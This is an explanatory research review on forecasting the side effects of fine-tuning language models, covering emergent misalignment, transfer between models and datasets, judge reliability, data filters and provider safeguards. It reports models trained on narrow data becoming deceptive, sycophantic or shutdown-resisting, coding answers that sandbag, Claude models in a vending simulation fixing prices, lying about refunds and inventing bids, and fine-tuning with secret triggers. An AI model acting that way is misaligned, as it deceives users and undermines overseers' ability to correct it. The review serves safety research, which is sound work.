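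The line also applies only to rates scored by the judge used to fit it. Mukherjee and colleagues had an LLM judge look for potentially dangerous advice, then rescored the medical and DIY answers with the stricter alignment test that Betley and colleagues used. The highest in-domain rate fell from 98 to 25 percent, though the relationship remained close to a straight line, with similar slopes.

A more basic limit is that the line can't be used before any training, because a developer needs a run to learn the in-domain rate. If the finished model is available, asking it a few hundred questions about cybersecurity would be more accurate than estimating from the line. The line may be more useful for planning, because lighter training mostly moves a model to a lower point on the same line. A developer could do a light run and estimate how much unsafe advice would spread to other domains if heavier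 training raised the in-domain rate.

The method also can't predict a behaviour that doesn't appear on the training subject, because there is no in-domain rate to start from.

### Changing the recipe

In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, adjusting the usual training settings mostly failed to keep a behaviour within the subject it was trained on. They tried low-rank training and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Neither changed the slope by more than 0.13 for the larger Qwen model trained on medical advice. These settings reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly because the model learned less of it on the training subject.

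In the financial-advice runs of Zhang and colleagues, models that fit the training data more closely were also more misaligned. Training loss correlated at 0.84 with the model's alignment score on 320 questions about harmful topics. Among runs of one model on one dataset, training loss may therefore roughly predict side effects before anyone tests for them.

Training only some of the layers had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs that trained only the first three layers with runs that trained only the last three. For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

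If the intercept stays the same, a lower slope reduces the forecast of unsafe advice when more than half of in-domain answers are unsafe, but raises it when fewer than half are. This is because the slope multiplies the in-domain probit, which is zero at 50 percent and negative below it. In the cybersecurity example, training only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.60 instead of 0.77. With the same invented intercept, the lower slope reduces the forecast from 60 to 54 percent when 80 percent of medical answers are unsafe, and raises it from 15 to 18 percent when 20 percent are.

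The intercept can change as well, so the researchers also compared actual rates. They paired runs that trained the first three layers of a model with runs that trained its last three, matching in-domain rates to within two percentage points. Over 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first reduced unsafe advice on other subjects by a median of only 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points in the 376 comparisons where both models had learned the behaviour well, giving unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely in both cases.

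It isn't clear why the choice of layers matters for unsafe advice. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. But the researchers found the same decline in slope when they trained a model on reading comprehension and scored it against reference answers, so the decline doesn't seem to come from using LLM judges. A developer who switches to training only the last layers should fit a new line, because a line fitted to ordinary runs would often predict too much unsafe advice.

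### From a small model to a larger one

Training a small model on a dataset first is a way to look for side effects that takes little compute, provided that larger models respond the same way. Ye and colleagues tested this with the 6,575 datasets they had found using Qwen3-1.7B. They fine-tuned five other models on each dataset: two small Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion weights, and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They counted an effect as transferring if it exceeded the same kind of threshold as before, set separately for each model, but no longer required at least three responses to show the behaviour.

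Most of the side effects transferred. The largest model, with about eight times as many weights as the original, showed the intended behaviour for 82 percent of the datasets. The following table includes only datasets that affected all five models.

| Datasets | Share that affected all five models |
|---|---|
| Whole collection | 72% |
| Intended to produce a nineteenth-century persona | 85% |
| Intended to normalise drinking and driving | 55% |
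| Side effect correctly predicted by the auditor models | 84% |
| Side effect missed by all three auditor models | 53% |

More than 90 percent of the datasets affected the Llama models, even though Llama comes from a different company. The smaller share for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model suggests that differences in size may matter more than differences in family, at least among these models. These results also suggest that the effects depend less on a particular model's weights than subliminal learning from number sequences does, since subliminal learning was strongest between closely related models.

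The most surprising side effects were the least likely to transfer between models, so testing on a small model is least reliable for the effects that someone reading the data would also miss. These effects may be weaker. If a dataset only slightly increases a behaviour in one model, the effect could easily fall below the threshold in another, and auditors may also find a faint signal harder to notice.

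Differences between models probably don't explain some of the failures to transfer. Ye and colleagues retrained the same 1.7-billion-weight model on 540 datasets from their later collection, and only 75 percent raised the intended behaviour above the threshold again. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 72 percent because the test used newer questions and a different judge, but even an identical model would not have reproduced every effect.

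The threshold is also low enough to count some changes that have little to do with the particular dataset. If a model never showed a behaviour before fine-tuning, one faint instance afterwards could cross it. Ye and colleagues found that even ordinary training data raised some behaviours above the threshold. For their later collection, they therefore also required a dataset's score to be more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. The transfer figures come from the earlier collection, which lacked this requirement, so they probably overstate how often a distinctive side effect transfers.

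These experiments can't show how often a small model fails to show an effect that appears in a larger one, because every dataset in the collection had already affected the small model. There is reason to expect such cases, given the earlier failure to reproduce known examples of surprising generalisation in models with up to 14 billion weights. A side effect in a small model is therefore a good reason to test for it in a larger one, but the absence of a side effect is weak evidence that the data are safe.

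Larger models can also resist data that affects smaller ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the same 13 datasets. One of the newest, with 27 billion weights, barely changed.

### From one dataset to another

Results transfer well between datasets that teach the same kind of behaviour in similar conversations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On the same 168 questions from other subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time. The medical result alone would have been a good estimate for sports and a fair one for finance.

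The three models also came to prefer similar answers. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how much fine-tuning increased the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. The average increase was 0.45 for the medical model, 0.47 for the financial and 0.41 for the sports. The financial model's increase was slightly larger than the medical model's, even though the medical model had produced all the misaligned answers. The researchers had selected these pairs from the medical model's output, but each model's preference for the misaligned answer also rose on nine of ten further pairs.

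Datasets on less similar subjects can have very different effects. In *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning*, Mishra, Arulvanan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data from a range of subjects and found that the rate of misaligned answers varied from 0 percent after training on wrong answers to maths problems to 87.67 percent after training on trivia about gore films. An average over past datasets would have predicted either result poorly.

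The zero for maths doesn't mean that such data are harmless. Domingues and colleagues also found no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions after training on wrong maths answers or on insecure code. But when they tested for particular behaviours outside the training subject, the maths data had increased deception. They express each increase as a share of the largest one possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

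Here $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards. For deception, the average over the eight models was 0.31, which would raise a rate of 60 percent to about 72 percent. Insecure code had a smaller effect on discrimination, at 0.18. A developer who relied on an earlier result of zero on the eight questions would have missed both changes.

The subject can also matter when the answers are good. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the upvoted ones caused some too. A developer who sees misalignment after training on bad chemistry answers therefore can't assume that the errors caused all of it.

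Mishra and colleagues used membership-inference scores to help predict which datasets would cause the most misalignment. Researchers normally use such scores to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen before, so a simple score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_M(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

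where $T$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. As an invented example, a text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69, while one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 would score −2.30. The first text is more likely to be familiar, but it might also just be easy to predict, like a common greeting. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting the score that another model gives the same text.

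Unlike the in-domain rate, this score can be calculated on a model before any training. But it measures how predictable a text is, not whether the text is harmful, and sound and dangerous medical advice may be equally predictable to a model. The score would therefore be more useful for comparing datasets that a developer already suspects than for finding harmful ones among ordinary data.

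## How reliable are the outcomes that forecasts are scored against?

Researchers judge a forecast by comparing it with a measurement of the trained model. This comparison can make a forecast look better or worse than it is if a second training run on the same data would give a different result, or if the measurement misses much of what training changed.

### Effects that disappear on retraining

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data produces different models, partly because the training program shuffles the examples. Ye and colleagues retrained their small Qwen model on 540 datasets. Under the looser rule, 75 percent of the datasets passed again, and 66 percent did under the stricter rule, which allows for the effect of ordinary data.

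Some of this loss is expected, because the collection only includes datasets whose scores passed a threshold, and a few probably passed by luck. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the original runs and the new ones. The datasets that failed the second time had a median original score of 0.089, compared with 0.103 for those that passed. This gap is too small for a developer to tell reliably from the original score which effects would last.

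Chance limits even a perfect forecaster. Suppose that training on a dataset causes a behaviour with probability $p$, and the forecaster gives it a probability of $f$. The expected Brier score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The best possible forecast, $f = p$, removes the first term but not the second. For a dataset that causes the behaviour in two runs out of three, the second term is 0.22, only slightly below the 0.25 scored by always answering 0.5. Many datasets are probably more predictable than that, but confirming this would require training on each one several times.

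Chen and colleagues simulated asking the trained models the same questions again to see how much their benchmark's outcomes depend on chance in the models' answers. About 2 percent of all the yes-or-no outcomes would change, and about 6 percent of the positive ones. Their forecaster's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 when they raised the threshold for a positive outcome or dropped the smallest rises. These checks don't cover chance in the training, which may matter more.

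### A quick recovery that depended on answer length

Researchers can also measure an outcome correctly but attribute it to the wrong cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. They wanted to know how easily good data would repair a misaligned model, and whether bad data would then misalign it again.

The researchers used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one that GPT-4o had written. Some runs went from bad advice to good and back to bad, and others started and ended with good advice. At regular intervals, they asked the model the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment, 50 times each, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers.

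Researchers concluded that a difference in answer length explained most of one model's apparent rapid recovery from misalignment. Training the model on bad advice had misaligned it. Training it on 40 good examples then seemed to undo most of the damage, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice did misalign the repaired model.

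It isn't clear why length mattered so much. A longer answer gives the model more text to learn from, and a model that has learned to write long answers may also get better scores from the judge. The main experiments used one model and one dataset, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. Emergent misalignment came back after the correction, so the results don't suggest that it is an illusion, despite the paper's title. But the bad advice was the same in both experiments, and someone who read the data and forecast that the second round of it would do harm would have been wrong in the first experiment and right in the second.

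The researchers also looked for a sign inside the model that could confirm when misalignment begins. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of training turns sharply at about that point. To measure such turns, Rao and colleagues compared the newly trained weights $v$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$\cos\left(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\right)$$

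The measure is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has reversed. It spiked around step 200 of the first bad phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and the later phases had no such spike. For now, a developer can't use this measure in place of testing what the model does.

### Several side effects from one dataset

A forecast usually names one behaviour, but most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues retested caused several. They tested each retrained model for all 18 behaviours in their later collection. Among the datasets that reproduced their intended effect, 96 percent caused at least one other behaviour, with an average of four others.

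Three behaviours appeared after training on more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown (71 percent), endorsing a user's delusions (68 percent) and arguing for faster AI development over caution (56 percent). When these three are excluded, 84 percent of the datasets still caused at least one unintended behaviour, with an average of 2.2. Testing for more behaviours would presumably reveal others.

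The choice of answer key matters here, as it did in the human study. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, all three auditor models were wrong on 44 percent of the 540 datasets. When any behaviour that the dataset caused counted as correct, the share fell to 28 percent, or to 36 percent if the two most common behaviours earned no credit.

### Models with the same misalignment rate can differ

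Many studies measure the outcome only as the share of misaligned answers to a few general questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to find out what this measure misses. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers excluded items on the subject of its training data.

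For 12 of their 13 training datasets, they also trained all eight models on good answers to the same prompts. Those models barely changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the rises. The table below gives the average rises over the 13 datasets, again as a share of the largest rise possible.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
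| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A forecast that Gemma-4-31B would hardly change would be right about most behaviours but badly wrong about deception. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B changed by similar amounts overall, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more sycophantic.

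The researchers also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the usual eight questions. The rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.84 with the average rise across the eight behaviours, so it is a good guide to how much a model has changed, but a poorer guide to which behaviours have changed. The researchers compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, looking at the behaviour on which each pair differed most. The median difference was 0.28, about four times what chance in the choice of test items would produce. In pairs that differed by more than 0.20, the behaviour was most often deception.

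The choice of test can reverse a ranking of datasets. Training on sycophantic answers and on invented facts caused average rises of 0.33 and 0.31, each more than twice the rise from bad financial advice. But on the eight questions, financial advice produced the highest rate, 18 percent, followed by sycophancy at 17 percent and invented facts at 8 percent. A forecaster asked which dataset will do the most harm therefore needs to know which test will be used to measure harm.

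The result for Qwen3.8-27B is the hardest to interpret. Its rate of misaligned behaviour went from 13.5 to 13.7 percent, which could be because the model resists bad data or because of the training method. The researchers used low-rank training, which reached the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The other 48 combine information across a text by a different mechanism, which the training left unchanged. Another training method might therefore affect this model much more.

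Ministral's high scores are also uncertain. It lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge. The researchers also trained each model on each dataset only once, so small differences between models may not reappear if the training is repeated.

### Multiple-choice questions and LLM judges

A model may reject flattery on Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which list it beside three better answers, but still flatter a user who shares a poem in conversation.

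One of their own experiments suggests that the difference matters. They used their forecasting signals to remove suspicious examples from a sample of ordinary training data, then trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose less after this training than after training on the full sample. They also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI system holds long test conversations with another. Its misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full sample, but this gap was within the margin of error.

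Conversations are more realistic, but they need a scorer, usually an LLM judge. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand for harmfulness, and the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-5.4's was only 0.60. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 1,000 answers, agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as the human scorers did.

This moderate agreement doesn't invalidate the results. Random errors by a judge make a forecaster look worse than it is, but averaging over many answers removes most of them. In Ye and colleagues' work, Gemma 4 scored the trained models' answers during the search for datasets, and Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the same answers afterwards. The two judges' average scores for whole datasets had a correlation of 0.96. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. For example, if GPT-5.4 were too harsh on advice, and questions that ask for advice happened to lie close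 to the training data, distance would seem to predict harm better than it does.

Small decisions about scoring can also change the result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether an answer exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. A forecast that the rate would exceed 6 percent could therefore be right or wrong depending only on the judge and rules used.

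Harmless but unusual data can produce rates of misaligned answers in the same range. Gupta and colleagues found a rate of 5.9 percent after training Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5 percent after separately training it on answers about excrement. They recommend treating such rates as a baseline, since a similar rate after training on insecure code may have little to do with the code being insecure.

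A judge can also count a confused answer as evidence of the target behaviour. One of Ye and colleagues' example datasets contains ordinary advice about houseplants, stripped screws and puppies, and is supposed to cause a nineteenth-century persona. When they asked the trained model what year it was, its three highest-scoring answers were the 1950s, the early 1900s and about 1892, which the model gave as the year of the Great Fire of London. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted all three as partial matches.

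Only one of these dates is in the nineteenth century, and a small model that is bad at dates might give any of them. Six of the 81 test answers scored above zero, which was enough for the dataset to enter the collection. A forecaster who expected no new persona would have been marked wrong, perhaps unfairly. To reduce false positives in their later collection, the researchers revised the scoring instructions using transcripts that people had labelled.

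### Settings chosen after the result

Some methods look more accurate because the researchers chose a setting after seeing how well each one worked. Suppose that a useless method has nine possible settings, and that each has a one in five chance of giving a forecast close to the truth. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one comes close is

$$1 - 0.8^9 \approx 0.87$$

A researcher who reports only the best setting would therefore appear to have a good method 87 percent of the time. In practice, neighbouring settings give similar forecasts, so the advantage is smaller, but a developer still wouldn't have it.

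Both methods that use a dataset's average activation had the advantage of being reported at their best setting. Wang and colleagues reported the best multiplier, and Li and colleagues reported the best layer. For Gemma, Li and colleagues used layer 39 to compare fine-tuning with prompting and layer 20 to test changes of wording. They may have had good reason to change layers, since the second analysis averaged activations over the whole response, but a developer would have to pick a layer without seeing the results.

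GPT-4o's misalignment rate was much lower on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, which suggests that the choice of test questions can have the same effect.

A pre-registered forecast would avoid these problems. Before training, the researchers would publish the forecast, the dataset, the model, the training recipe and the number of runs. They would also fix the test questions, the judge, the threshold and every setting of the forecasting method. They could tune the method on older datasets beforehand, and try other settings afterwards if they reported those results separately. They would need to publish the forecasts that failed, or readers would see only the successes.

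Testing on held-out cases gives some of the same protection. Chen and colleagues made their design choices on a separate group of datasets and kept each model's threshold as first calculated. If researchers later find a flaw in the scoring, they can report results under both the original and corrected rules, as Ye and colleagues did after their human study.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What the forecaster may see | What it predicts | New models or data in the test? | Main result |
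|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt (Berczi and colleagues) | Up to 90 training examples | Which character the model adopts | Nothing fitted to past results | Matched training on one of four datasets |
| Examples in a prompt (Liu and colleagues) | Eight training answers | Misaligned answers on other subjects | No trained models for comparison | 30.0 and 31.6 points more misalignment when shown as the model's own replies |
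| Model trained to answer as its fine-tuned self | A few examples, and results of earlier fine-tuning | Answers on other subjects | New data and questions, same model | Smaller errors than ordinary prompting with a 4-billion-weight model |
| Projection onto a trait direction (Kowal and colleagues) | The data and the model's activations | Which rows teach a named trait | Nothing fitted to past results | Worked well for opinions and medical advice, poorly for maths errors |
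| Adding the data's average activation (Wang and colleagues) | The data and the model's activations | How often a named behaviour appears | Best of several multipliers reported | Pandas 25.8% (actual 30.0%), Reagan 22.0% (actual 98.4%), New York in the wrong direction |
| Distance from the data (Li and colleagues) | Training prompts and the model's activations | Which questions get harmful answers | Best layer reported | Average correlation of −0.73 |
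| Reading the data (Ye and colleagues) | 10 to 150 examples and a list of eight behaviours | Which behaviour appears | Nothing fitted to past results | People 63%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, guessing 50% |
| Prompted language models (Chen and colleagues) | 100 examples and a description of the model | Whether a named failure increases | Nothing fitted to past results | AUROC 0.48–0.65 |
| Prompted models with weaker models' results (Chen and colleagues) | The same, plus results of training weaker models on the same data | Whether a named failure increases | New models, but known results for the same data | AUROC 0.72–0.76 |
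| Combined signals (Chen and colleagues) | The data, the untrained model's answers and results from other datasets | Whether a named failure increases | New models and new data | AUROC 0.801, Brier score 0.134 |
| Rate on the training subject (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Test results from the finished model | Rate on another subject | New models, same subjects | Median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy |

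Chen and colleagues tested all three methods on the same cases, so the results can be compared directly. The combined forecaster did best, even though one of the other methods had access to how weaker models had responded to the same data. The people and GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on the same datasets, although the model read more of each one.

The table can't be used to rank the other methods, because an AUROC of 0.801 for predicting whether a failure will increase can't be compared directly with a correlation of −0.73 for predicting where harmful answers will appear. The method with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy needs a model that has already been trained, so its result is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures.

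## What can a fine-tuning provider do with a forecast?

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that might try to cheat it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, this training also contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered the connection only after releasing Opus 4.7. Anthropic then left this training out of Opus 4.8.

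Much of the public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, had seen recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7, form price cartels, lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and the testers found none of the earlier lying.

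Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it paid honest suppliers about twice as much. Anthropic links both weaknesses to the missing training. Long reasoning was another cause. The model did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's context more often, which forced it to compress its notes and lose more information.

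A forecast could have warned Anthropic earlier, but the company would still have had to choose between a model that lies and one that falls for scams. In May 2026, it said it was working on training to improve business skills without the dishonesty. Judging by later models, this seems difficult. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier misbehaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

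Existing forecasters might also have missed the problem. Anthropic discusses the case as an effect of "training environments", which suggests reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its responses during training, so a forecaster can't analyze them beforehand. Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster only on supervised fine-tuning.

### Training on customers' data

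Anthropic chose the data for Opus 4.7 and could drop part of it. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers has less control, because the customer chooses the data to get a particular behaviour. The provider may have little idea what the data are for. Most customers would be as surprised by a harmful side effect as the provider, but a few may be trying to remove a model's safety training.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences: filtering the dataset for harmful content, testing the trained model, and moderating its responses while people use it. As of March 2025, Microsoft checked customers' training data on its Azure service for categories of harm such as hate, self-harm and violence. If the harm exceeded a set severity, the job failed, and Microsoft didn't charge the customer and sent them a message naming the categories. If the data passed, Microsoft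 tested the trained model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it.

OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models themselves. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with the original models on 14 January. Many of the experiments on emergent misalignment used those two models, and outsiders will no longer be able to repeat them. Other providers, and companies that fine-tune open models, still have to decide which data to accept.

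Content filters usually miss side effects that depend on the dataset as a whole. In its simplest form, a filter gives each example a harm score $h(x_i, y_i)$ and rejects the dataset if

$$\max_i h(x_i, y_i) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest score the provider will accept. The 90 facts that match Hitler's life would pass, since even the highest of their scores would be close to zero. Lowering $\tau$ far enough to catch them would reject an enormous number of ordinary datasets. The sets of houseplant and cooking advice that Ye and colleagues found would pass for the same reason.

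Testing the finished model can catch some of these cases, but only if the tests include a situation that brings out the behaviour. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that an attacker can combine innocent-looking data with a secret trigger, so that both the dataset and the trained model pass inspection.

Filters can also reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini as unsafe. The customer had trained GPT-3.5 on the same data without trouble, and OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the examples, even at a very sensitive setting. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a model that failed the safety tests after training on a dataset that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. These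 individual complaints show how little a customer can do about an unexplained refusal, but not how common such errors are.

### Using a forecast to clean the data

A forecast may help a filter by telling it what to look for. Chen and colleagues built a filter that works in rounds:

1. A language model summarises the patterns of behaviour in the dataset.
2. It forecasts the probability that training will increase each failure, and explains which kinds of rows are responsible.
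3. If no forecast exceeds the level expected from harmless data, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, a classifier reads each row along with the forecast and removes the rows that clearly show a predicted failure. The next round starts with what is left.

The first experiment tested whether the forecast makes the classifier more accurate. The dataset mixed 500 harmless answers with 250 flattering replies about business and 250 coding answers that showed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The classifier found 2 percent of the sandbagging answers (about five) without the forecast and 21 percent with it.

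Part of this gain came from the wording of the instructions, which mentioned signs of overconfidence and flattery but nothing resembling sandbagging. With neutral wording and no forecast, the classifier found 9 percent of the sandbagging rows, so the forecast still more than doubled the number found. It also raised the F1 score, which combines the share of bad rows found with the share of removals that were correct, from 0.68 to 0.75. But even the best version missed almost four in five of the sandbagging rows. A half-hearted coding answer is hard to recognise on its own, since many honest answers are mediocre too.

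The researchers then cleaned 1,000 rows of UltraChat that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. A classifier with the forecast removed 244 rows, while the same kind of classifier without it removed 109. They trained four models on each version of the data and measured the average rise across 15 failures on their multiple-choice questions, counting any fall as zero. Filtering with the forecast gave the smallest rise on all four models, although it tied with the classifier without the forecast on one.

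Removing any 244 rows might have had a similar effect, so the researchers also deleted 244 at random. They ran this comparison on a slightly different set of models. The figures are average rises in percentage points.

| Model | All 1,000 rows | After forecast-based filtering | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
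| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the filter, both initially and when the researchers repeated the filter's selection. On Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the misalignment. There is no obvious reason why losing a quarter of an ordinary dataset should do that, so chance differences between training runs may be at least as large as the filter's benefit. The benefit was also tiny on most models. Chen and colleagues consider a change of half a percentage point too small to matter in practice, and the benefit was clearly larger than that only on Qwen3.5-4B.

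The filter did better when there was more to remove. When the researchers replaced 100 of the 1,000 rows with flattering business advice, the filter reduced the rise in misalignment by 26 percent on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59 percent on Nemotron. Deleting half of the data at random didn't help.

It is unclear whether the filter improves behaviour in conversation. In the Petri test of GPT-4.1, scores rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, a tiny difference on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with 1,500 conversations for each version, the true change with the filtered data could be anywhere from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.40, allowing for the similarity between conversations about the same failure. In a separate set of conversations with at most 10 turns instead of 30, the rise was slightly larger with the filtered data (0.31) than with the full data (0.26).

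For now, a provider has little reason to run such a filter on data that already look clean. It seems more useful when a substantial minority of a dataset's rows share a fault that moderation doesn't cover, such as flattery.

### How many alarms would be false

A provider could also use a forecast to decide which jobs need attention. Chen and colleagues' combined forecaster was right about 70 percent of the time on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but harmful jobs are probably much rarer in practice. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 1 percent of which would make a model harmful, and the forecaster is right 70 percent of the time for both harmful and harmless jobs.

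| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,040 | 6,960 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged job is harmful is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.023$$

or about one in 43. If 22 percent of the jobs were harmful, as in the researchers' own test set, about 40 percent of the flags would be correct. The forecaster's accuracy is the same in both cases, and only the number of harmless jobs has changed.

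The provider could reduce the false alarms by flagging only the jobs with the highest forecasts, but it would then miss most of the harmful ones. As a rough guide, if the forecaster's scores for harmful and harmless jobs follow bell curves of equal width and its AUROC is 0.80, a cut-off that flags 1 percent of the harmless jobs would catch about 13 percent of the harmful ones. The provider would get 112 flags, of which 13 would be correct.

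To catch 70 of the 100 harmful jobs and be right about half of the jobs it flags, the forecaster could wrongly flag at most 70 of the 9,900 harmless jobs, or 0.7 percent. No method tested so far comes close to this performance.

### What to do with a flagged job

A provider that refused every flagged job would turn away about 42 harmless customers for each harmful dataset. It would also struggle to tell customers what to fix, because the problem may not be in any particular row. Refusal makes sense only when the provider has stronger evidence than a forecast, or when the possible harm is severe.

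Closer testing suits a weak forecaster better, because a false alarm then only uses some computing time and delays the job. Testing the 3,040 flagged jobs would cover 70 of the 100 harmful ones, while testing the same number at random would cover about 30. If the closer tests detect 90 percent of harmful models and wrongly fail 1 percent of harmless ones, the provider would block 63 harmful models and about 30 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be right. The 30 harmful jobs that the forecaster missed would still go through unless the provider kept running its ordinary tests on every job.

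A forecast can also help the provider choose what to include in those tests. If the forecast is flattery, the provider can test how the model responds to users who propose bad plans. For open models, the provider can use the distance method of Li and colleagues to choose questions close to the training data.

Changing the data is easier for a company that trains its own models than for one that serves customers. Anthropic could remove its business training and accept the loss of skill, but a customer who pays for a negotiating assistant may not. Deleting rows from a customer's dataset without telling them would also make the resulting model harder for them to understand. A provider could instead keep the customer's examples and add others that discourage a side effect.

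### Safeguards during training

If a safeguard is cheap enough, the provider can apply it to every job and has less need of a forecast. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of safeguard that a provider could use without changing its customers' examples:

- **KL penalty:** training penalises the model for drifting from its original responses, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
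- **Activation penalty:** training penalises changes in the model's activations, in a method called LDIFS.
- **Preventive steering:** the provider adds an "evil" trait direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The model can then fit bad examples without becoming more evil itself.
- **Inoculation prompting:** the system prompt tells the model during training that it is evil and malicious.
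- **Interleaving:** the provider mixes ordinary, well-behaved examples into the customer's data.

For the last method, the researchers also tried choosing the added examples instead of drawing them at random. They measured the average loss per token that a response received from the aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and from several deliberately misaligned models, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$. They then ranked the candidates by

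$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

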